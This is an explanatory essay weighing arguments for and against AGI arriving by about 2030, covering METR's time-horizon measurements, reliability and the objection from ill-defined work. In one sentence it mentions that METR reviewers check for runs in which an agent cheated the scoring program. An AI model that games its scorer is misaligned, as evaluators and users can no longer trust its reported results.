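# The case against AGI arriving within a few years, and how it compares with the case for it

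## What "AGI soon" meant in 2025, and what an objection has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. At the start of 2025, the heads of three leading AI companies thought it was close. Sam Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", though he gave no date. Windows Central reported from Davos that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost everything" around 2027 or somewhat later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away".

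The view that AGI is likely within about two to five years of the date of the forecast is called "short timelines". Its critics object that AI remains weak at work nobody can clearly specify or check, that it lacks abilities people have, that money and chips will run out, that firms adopt new technology slowly, and that the people who make these forecasts profit from them.

### Definitions and dates

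The three executives were forecasting slightly different things. McKay's *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI* quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". Much of that work is physical, so on a literal reading an AI that could do every office job might still not qualify. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people and no surprising weak spots. His test was whether the system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. In a statement Anthropic released in February 2025, Amodei forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

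Researchers have tried to define AGI more precisely. The "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises, separates depth (how well a system does a given task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt the test batteries that psychologists use on people to score models from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. A model must match the adult across the whole range of abilities, and according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems tested in 2025 did not. They were strong on knowledge but badly deficient in other areas, including storing long-term memories. The same paper points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a model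 passes if it performs only when prompted.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for even odds of AGI was 2047. On a separate question about the automation of all human jobs, the median was 2116. Some of that gap may reflect careless answers, since Todd finds them inconsistent with one another.

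Differences in wording do not explain all of the spread. Hassabis claims to have held one consistent idea of AGI for many years, yet his estimates have changed. In January 2025 he said "three to five years". By March his estimate was five to ten years, as Browne (2025) reported in *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*, and it was the same in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By June 2026 he was saying "only a few years", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*.

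That last article is a primer by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He published it in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. It gives the arguments for and against short timelines, and it is useful partly because Todd does not rely on the word AGI. In 2025 he took AGI to mean roughly human level or better at most cognitive tasks, but he thought it more sensible to forecast particular abilities.

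### Four milestones that people run together

People may use "AGI" to mean a system that reasons better than almost anyone for an hour. Todd thought in March 2025 that this had basically arrived. But doing a job takes much more than an hour of good reasoning. He compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to a clever new colleague who answers a question or two on the first day and then leaves the company.

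Automated AI research is a different milestone, in which AI does the work of AI developers with little or no human labour. Todd cares about this milestone most because it could speed up everything else, and he sets a fairly low threshold for a possible acceleration. Once AI tools make researchers more than twice as productive, the effect resembles doubling the research workforce.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, splits this milestone into stages. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company that had one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A more advanced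 stage than either is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same forecaster can therefore give a different date for each of these three stages, all of which a newspaper would call AGI.

Remote-work automation means AI that can do every job that can be done through a computer, at a competitive cost. Todd expected this to take longer than automating research because of a long tail of bottlenecks. Jobs involve colleagues, unwritten context and projects that run for months. AI research, by contrast, happens entirely on computers, AI developers understand it better than any other field, and they can automate it without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

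A large effect on the economy depends on all of this and on adoption. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while even if AI advanced quickly, with people still working as doctors, baristas and plumbers. He also thought wide use might come late and then suddenly, in which case adoption would be a poor measure of what AI can do until then.

Evidence about one milestone can mislead about another. In October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, but Todd wrote in that month's update to the 80,000 Hours primer that it could not do most jobs. A reader could wrongly conclude that AGI had arrived by looking only at the theorems, or that nothing had happened by looking only at employment figures.

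### How developers make a model, and the four drivers of progress

Todd's forecast rests on four things developers do to improve their systems. He calls them drivers.

**Pretraining** is the first stage of training. A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer feeds in text with something missing, usually the next word, and the network predicts what is missing. A program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This happens trillions of times. More computing power allows more parameters and more text, and in the past each tenfold increase brought a steady gain across many tests. Researchers have also found algorithms that get more out of the same chips, so they often speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the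 gain from better algorithms. Most of the improvement from GPT-2, which in 2019 could stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams, came from pretraining on a much larger scale.

**Reinforcement learning** comes afterwards. A raw text predictor often produces strange output, so developers first had people rate its answers and adjusted the model towards the ones they liked. The optimism of early 2025 came from a newer method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The developer sets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as one in mathematics. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. If the answer is right, the training program makes the model more likely to reason that way in future.

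Before 2023, using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step did not seem to work. Each step was so unreliable that long chains of reasoning went wrong, and if a model never reaches a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. Later the method worked very well. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts struggle to answer even with half an hour to search Google. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, and in late 2024 it got 70% of the questions right, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields.

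The method also generates its own training data, as Todd explains in the 80,000 Hours primer. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on those. The whole method requires a way to check answers. Todd saw some gains spill over into areas without such a check (o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without special training), and he considered it a crucial open question how far this would go.

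**More thinking time** is the third driver. A reasoning model can spend longer on a question by writing out more intermediate steps, which takes more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose steadily as it let the model run for up to a hundred times longer. A user can also run the same problem many times and take the most common answer. With either method, someone with a valuable problem can pay heavily for performance that would otherwise be a year or two away. Developers can then train the next model to give the same answers without the extra time, and repeat the process with that model.

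The fourth driver is **agents**. An agent is a model given tools and memory so that it can carry out a task of many steps. It makes a plan, uses a tool such as a browser or code editor, stores the result, revises the plan and repeats. Reliability matters because errors compound over many steps. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right completes a twenty-step task about 12% of the time, while one with a 99% chance completes it 82% of the time. A modest improvement per step can therefore make a useless product useful. In March 2025 Todd wrote that agents worked "a bit" and called agency the most uncertain of the four drivers. According to the 2026 update, agents had "started to work a lot".

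### The case for AGI by 2030

Todd does not number his premises, but the argument has this shape:

1. The four drivers can continue until about 2028. The companies can afford the computing power, and there are enough chips and data.
2. Performance will go on following the drivers. If recent trends hold, models in 2028 will have expert knowledge in every field, will reason better than people and will finish projects of several weeks unaided.
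3. Models like that can do a good part of AI research. Better algorithms then give better models, which find better algorithms, and progress can speed up without more chips. This is the software feedback loop.
4. Somewhere between 2028 and 2032, money, chips, electricity and trained researchers start to run short. Unless AI is by then pushing its own development along, progress slows.

A sceptic could also argue for the fourth premise. Todd uses it to argue that the chance of AGI is concentrated in the next few years, while inputs are growing fastest, and drops afterwards. So if AGI does not come by the early 2030s, he thinks it could come much later.

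The argument depends most on its second premise, which combines two claims. One is that the measured scores will keep rising. For this, Todd relies mainly on time-horizon measurements, which track the length of task a model can complete. The other is that a model with those scores could do the work the scores are meant to represent.

In March 2025 Todd put about even odds on AI with transformative effects by around 2030. He said his figure moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day, but he thought a probability below 10% for AGI before 2030 was clearly overconfident. The October 2026 update to the 80,000 Hours primer has three scenarios instead of two. Absent a major pause, Todd gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a medium path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. These figures can still shift by 25 percentage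 points. His estimate for the fastest scenario fell from 50% to 40% even though AI had progressed faster than he expected in the intervening eighteen months, but the scenarios also changed, and the medium one now includes near misses in the early 2030s.

Someone can have reasonable doubts about every step of the argument and still end up with a probability that Todd would accept. If someone gives each of the first three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, which is close to Todd's number. To get below 10%, their average confidence in each premise would have to fall under about 46%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the drivers might produce AGI without a feedback loop, and the three premises together do not guarantee a date.

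### The objections Todd raises himself

The strongest objection, he thinks, is that AI will stay poor at ill-defined tasks even as it becomes superhuman at clearly defined, separate ones and its benchmark scores keep climbing. Ill-defined tasks have no clear specification and no quick, agreed check of success, and AI will struggle with them most when they are long and need a lot of context. Developers cannot easily reinforce success that nobody can verify, and the training data contains few examples of such work.

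The next step in the objection is that most knowledge jobs consist largely of this sort of work. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output doesn't quite double. On this view, people remain the bottleneck, AI remains a tool, revenue doesn't cover training runs above $10 billion, and progress slows sharply after about 2028.

Todd's other objections in 2025 were a mixed bag:

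- Thinking alone may not be worth much, because innovation comes from learning by doing throughout the economy.
- Larger pretraining runs might disappoint.
- Poor visual perception might keep AI from using computers well.
- Benchmarks might overstate progress, because test questions had leaked into the training data or because messy work is hard to test.
- A recession, a war over Taiwan or a regulatory crackdown could delay investment by years.
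- There might be bottlenecks nobody had foreseen.

By October 2026, Todd had dropped the worries about pretraining, perception and benchmarks from the list in the 80,000 Hours primer. He had added continual learning (lasting improvement from experience on the job, after training has ended) and the years it might take to collect real-world data. He had also promoted deliberate regulation to one of the two big reasons to expect slower progress, alongside the main objection. In 2025 the main objection was that progress on messy work might plateau. In the newer version, it is that AI may be starting from so far back that even four more years of progress would not be enough.

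### What an objection has to show

How much an objection must show depends on which claim it answers. Any serious reason to expect delay is enough to refute Amodei's claim that "geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Many such reasons could hold without refuting Todd's claim that the chance of AGI before 2030 is above 10% and deserves attention. Critics of short timelines often refute a claim like Amodei's and write as if they had also refuted one like Todd's.

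Objections also differ in what they attack. Some deny that the trend will continue, for example because of a chip shortage or a war. The timing matters for these, because a shortage that starts to slow progress in 2030 doesn't undermine a forecast for 2028. A new driver of progress may also replace one that fades. In 2024, just as many people thought progress from ever-larger pretraining runs was slowing, reinforcement learning on checkable problems took over. Todd thinks a new driver has appeared every year or two, and in 2026 he made this a fifth reason to expect progress. He is extrapolating from a short history, but a critic still has to show more than that one driver is fading to show that overall progress will slow. A deliberate slowdown by governments doesn't contradict the main forecasts, because Todd's odds assume no major pause, and Lifland and colleagues make a similar exception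 when they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Other objections are that the scores will rise without leading to AGI. One example is the argument from ill-defined work. 80,000 Hours (2025), in a newsletter on reasons to expect a longer path, contrasts making an accurate medical diagnosis, which AI could already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment. Such an objection succeeds only if the missing ability is necessary for the milestone in question and there is some reason to think it will still be missing at the predicted date.

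What AI can't do now has, on its own, been a bad guide to what it will soon be able to do. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a few months GPT-3.5 was answering the question with some consistency, and GPT-4 got it easily. But the usual reply to claims that AI lacks some ability is also incomplete. Todd points out that people learn messy jobs in a few decades, so in principle AI can too, which leaves open whether it will do so by 2030 or by 2060.

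Finally, an objection can discredit a source of evidence, for instance by showing that a benchmark is contaminated or that company leaders have a motive to exaggerate. If it succeeds, that evidence should be set aside, but what remains may still be enough. Todd has had to do this once, with a study cited in the original primer. The study reported that an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials, but MIT later investigated the paper and announced that it had no confidence in the data. Todd removed the study, which had only illustrated the case for AGI by 2030, so the premises were unchanged.

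## Extrapolating task length and benchmark scores

Todd's expectation that AI will finish projects of several weeks by 2028 comes mostly from one graph, first published in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It shows the length of the software tasks that the best AI at each date could complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. The points lie close to a straight line on a scale where each step up doubles the task length. Critics dispute both what the points mean and whether anyone should extend the line.

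### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from 170 tasks, each scored by a program. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person at most half a minute, 97 ran from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies to make it run 30 times faster.

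The researchers then timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts (an average that suits times differing by multiples). They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

Next, each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

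P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

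Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would raise or lower all the horizons together.

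A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AIs and a later set of 228 tasks. They found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the increase from there to an hour was in this easier range. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line again, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

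### What happened on messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than real work. To see how much this mattered, they scored the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau.

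This is the best early evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems. If messiness lowers performance but doesn't slow the rate of improvement, it delays AI by a fixed number of doublings. But the test was not very demanding, because a program could score even the messiest tasks, and the tasks mostly lacked several other features of real work that Kwa and colleagues list, including dealing with other agents and a need for high reliability. In the failed runs they read, agents struggled most with unclear feedback and with seeking out information.

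### The measure in late 2026

The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said the forecast already felt much too conservative.

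By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It needs many tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 failed few. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, insisted that the label "extremely noisy" was meant literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic.

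In November 2026 METR released a replacement suite with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. Because the tasks are longer, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The graph's vertical axis was based largely on timed human work in 2025, but its top end is now based largely on expert guesses.

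METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

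### Extending the line to 2028

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, it is H₀ × 2^(m/d) after m months. The starting point in March 2025 was about an hour. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, as roughly 55 minutes. December 2028 is 45 months after March 2025. The table also shows the result of starting from a horizon of one 40-hour week in November 2026.

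| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | 86 hours (two working weeks) |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 4 months | about 2,400 hours (more than a working year) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | about 480 hours (twelve working weeks) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 4 months | about 3,000 hours (a year and a half of work) |

Using a doubling time of four months instead of seven changes the 2025 forecast by a factor of 28. The four-month line has fit better so far. From March 2025 to November 2026, a seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from one hour to about 7, and a four-month doubling time would have taken it to 32. METR's estimate is a working week. The match is rough because the new suite isn't directly comparable with the old one, but the estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the seven-month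 line to be right.

Kwa and colleagues did a version of this calculation in 2025. They chose a month of work (167 hours) as their target because new employees take about that long to become useful, and an AI that could do a month of work might pick up the context of a job as they do. The seven-month trend put the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and the trend since 2024 put it as early as the start of 2027. They thought that agent training and, eventually, automated AI research were more likely to speed the trend up, while limits on computing power could slow it down. They also noted that AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. A trend with a fixed doubling time never reaches infinity, so anyone who uses it to date AGI has to pick a finite task length and argue that it is long enough.

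### Which trend to extend

No benchmark measures AGI, and a sceptic can fairly ask why forecasters extrapolate from software tasks in particular. METR does not claim that these tasks represent all work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page explaining METR's graph, reports similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

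That range matters more for AGI than for automated AI research. A field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter than in another lags behind it by about ten doublings, or a little over three years if the horizon doubles every four months and nearly six years if it doubles every seven. AGI must match people at most cognitive work, so its date depends on how many fields are that far behind. AI research is mostly software work, which is close to what METR measures.

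One alternative is to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this with item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results, so it can rank two models that never took the same test. The drawback is that the index has no natural unit, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, so ten extra points can't be converted into hours of work.

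The index and similar measures do show an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's gains on the index have been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a program can easily check the answer. Epoch found no speed-up on the fourth, a benchmark called WeirdML V2 on which models had no access to external tools, although it had little data from before the change. The three speed-ups may therefore all reflect the same thing, faster progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

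In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compared such lines with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for real work are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Converting the same models' scores on the Epoch index into time horizons gives lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively.

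That comparison is less damning than it looks, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to failures unrelated to length. Suppose one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy. Then success cannot rise above 80% at any length, and the measured horizon falls to almost nothing however able the model is. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of three replies to the article, along with the possibilities that Anthropic is far ahead and that the Epoch index is the wrong measure.

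Naam also found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This finding is harder to explain away. In Kwa and colleagues' data, performance on messier tasks was lower but improved at the same rate. If performance on real work also improves more slowly, the gap will widen each year, and we can infer little about jobs from the table above. Four months at one company is a short record compared with seven years of data, but it covers real work. Single scores are no safer a guide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

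### Leaked questions and lenient tests

Memorized answers explain little of METR's trend, though they were a serious worry with the older question-and-answer tests. Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in the training data, so a model can score well from memory. But METR (2026) keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on a small set of problems from METR's own code, which the models could not have seen, and the agents did about as well as expected given how long the problems took an outside contractor. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in October 2026 had no published answers.

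Even when a benchmark's tasks are private, developers can train a model on thousands of similar exercises. The higher score then reflects a real skill, but a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests.

Automatic scoring causes a separate problem, because code can pass every test and still not be good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an article on METR's research, reports that maintainers (the people who look after a software project) rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real programming problems. They rejected the changes for poor quality and for ignoring the project's conventions. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR has reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring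 program, but this review does not screen out mediocre code.

The usual reply is that stricter marking lowers the whole line without changing its slope, but this holds only if models improve at quality as well as at passing tests. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, success would never exceed 50%, and there would be no 50% horizon to plot. A rejected change can still be useful, since a maintainer may need ten minutes to tidy up what would have taken two hours to write. Lenient tests therefore weaken forecasts of AI working unsupervised much more than forecasts of AI making programmers faster.

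### The newcomer as yardstick

METR timed people who had never seen the code before, who are much slower than people who work on it every day. On problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. An hour on METR's scale may therefore correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of work for an experienced employee. METR accepts this and says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

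If the ratio is constant, it adds between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings. That is a delay of 16 to 29 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 9 to 17 months if each takes four. The shorter delay would be a problem for a forecast of 2027, but not a serious one for a forecast of 2030.

However, the ratio may grow with the length of the project. A newcomer can learn enough in a morning to fix a small bug, while some decisions depend on what a client said last year. Results on short tasks can't be used to estimate how fast the advantage of experience grows, and a longer horizon on self-contained tasks doesn't show that a model can acquire that experience. Kwa and colleagues' hope that a model with a one-month horizon would learn a job as a new employee does is a guess, because they did not test that ability.

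### Reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. In the earlier twenty-step example, an agent's chance of success was 12% at 90% reliability per step and 82% at 99%. This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that can notice and fix its mistakes. In Kwa and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failed runs, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

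Toby Ord, a philosopher, applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent's risk of failing is the same in every minute of a task, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying, and its 50% horizon is h, then its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to 0.9 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15h, so the 90% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon.

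If risk is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long in METR's measurements. The table applies both models to an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The right-hand column uses METR's curve, with a slope that makes the 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, METR's curve |
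|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

METR analysed its own modelling and found that other reasonable curves would lengthen recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, enough to close the gap with constant risk. The 99% row extrapolates well beyond the data, because METR has too few tasks to measure reliability that high. The risk may also not be constant. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that do not reason before answering, while a reasoning model's accuracy held fairly steady over a hundred turns.

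METR again replies by pointing to the growth rate. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. If the 90% horizon also grows at that pace, it trails the 50% horizon by about three or four doublings, which is roughly one year at the recent rate or two at the older rate. Requiring high reliability would then delay short timelines but not refute them.

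Both calculations assume that failure is random, but much of it isn't. METR examined GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With METR's split, four attempts would produce at least one success on only about 65% of tasks, and further attempts could not raise that above 67%.

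An agent does many long tasks far more reliably than its 50% horizon suggests, and an employer who knows which tasks those are can hand them over today. But identifying them requires checking the results, which is easy only for work that has a clear test of success.

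## The argument from ill-defined work

Clear tests of success matter even more to the developers who train AI than to the employers who use it. The objection that Todd considers strongest starts from this dependence, and it has four premises:

1. AI improves fastest at work whose success is cheap to check.
2. Nobody can check ill-defined work that way, and the training data contains few examples of it.
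3. Too little of the skill that models gain on checkable tasks transfers to ill-defined ones.
4. Most knowledge work is ill-defined, or depends on work that is.

The conclusion is that AI will remain a tool, however high the benchmark scores climb.

Two essays from early 2025 made versions of this case. In "Are we on the brink of AGI?" (also published as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*), Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, described a slow and a fast path to AGI. He set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that can replace people, at competitive cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, models keep improving at "neatly encapsulated" tasks, people separate such tasks from the rest of their work and give them to AI, and the world in 2035 is not drastically different. The fast path requires a way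 to apply models to messy problems, and Newman said he had no clear idea what that might be.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, was more definite. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalize much beyond domains with easy verification, and that having AI grade AI would bring only a one-off gain. He allowed that if AI solved mathematics, which he didn't expect, the rest of his forecast might be wrong too. In October 2026, AI solved hundreds of open problems, which is short of solving all of mathematics but well beyond what he seems to have had in mind. But programs can check mathematical proofs, so the same results also support the first premise.

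### Why cheap checking helps twice

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who shortened his timelines because of the same evidence. Early in 2026 he set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He reports in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) that the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to nudge them to keep going. The code was poor and the agents often chose the wrong priorities, but in some respects one of the programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product.

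Greenblatt says he had failed to appreciate that checking helps at two stages. During training, developers can reinforce successful attempts and see which training methods work. During use, the agent can check its own work by writing a set of tests, then repeatedly changing the program and running the tests until the budget runs out. A bad decision then wastes time but seldom ruins the project, because a later test usually exposes it.

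Greenblatt therefore ranks tasks by who can check them. AI does best on tasks that the agent can easily check for itself. It does worse on tasks that developers can check during training but the agent can't easily check while working, and worst on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. His impression is that most of the drop in performance comes between the first group and the second.

If he is right, an agent would be badly handicapped whenever it can't test its own work, even on tasks that developers can train it to do. The usual version of the objection would then be wrong to attribute the problem to training, and better tests in the workplace might extend what AI can do without any new training method.

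In March 2026 he put the 50% time horizon at somewhere between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. For tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than METR's. Together, these estimates make the horizon 40 to 60 times longer for the easily checked software tasks than for ordinary work at an AI company. Closing that gap would take between five and six doublings, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months and a little over three if it doubles every seven.

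A constant gap of two or three years would be only a minor problem for short timelines. But Greenblatt also finds that agents' judgment, by which he means making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, is improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. He gave his agents an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

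His tentative explanation is that judgment comes either from reinforcement learning in the same field or from pretraining, which he guesses advances at a third to half the pace of AI as a whole. On that guess, four years of general progress would bring only 16 to 24 months' worth of progress in judgment in fields without such reinforcement learning. He added that unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026 might shrink the problem. Overall, he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

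Ai2 (2026), a research institute, found similarly uneven gains on its benchmark for AI agents that do science. Top scores had risen since the previous year, with a large increase in the category for writing and running code.

### What makes a task ill-defined

People call work "ill-defined" for at least four reasons, and each needs a different solution. For example, a software engineer might have a week to make an online shop's search page "feel faster".

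Her first problem is that the goal is vague. She could measure how quickly the server answers, how soon the first results appear or how many shoppers give up, and each measure would lead her to change different things. Once she and her manager pick one, a program can check it. Choosing the measure is the ill-defined part of this job, and the right questions from a model could help with that.

Next she finds a slow piece of old code that seems to do nothing. A colleague remembers that it is there for one large customer, whose product codes break the normal system. Here the goal is clear, but she needs context. Access to the company's old messages would give a model some of this knowledge. The rest is unwritten, and new employees learn it over months on the job, which is why continual learning matters to this debate.

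She also has to choose how to store the search data. The option that is fastest today may fail when the catalogue is ten times larger, perhaps in two years. It will be clear by then whether she chose well, but that is too late to be much use for training. An AI developer can't wait two years for each result, and would struggle to tell which of a thousand decisions caused a failure.

Finally, two senior colleagues review her code and disagree about whether it is clean enough. More time and information might not settle the disagreement, because the reviewers value different things.

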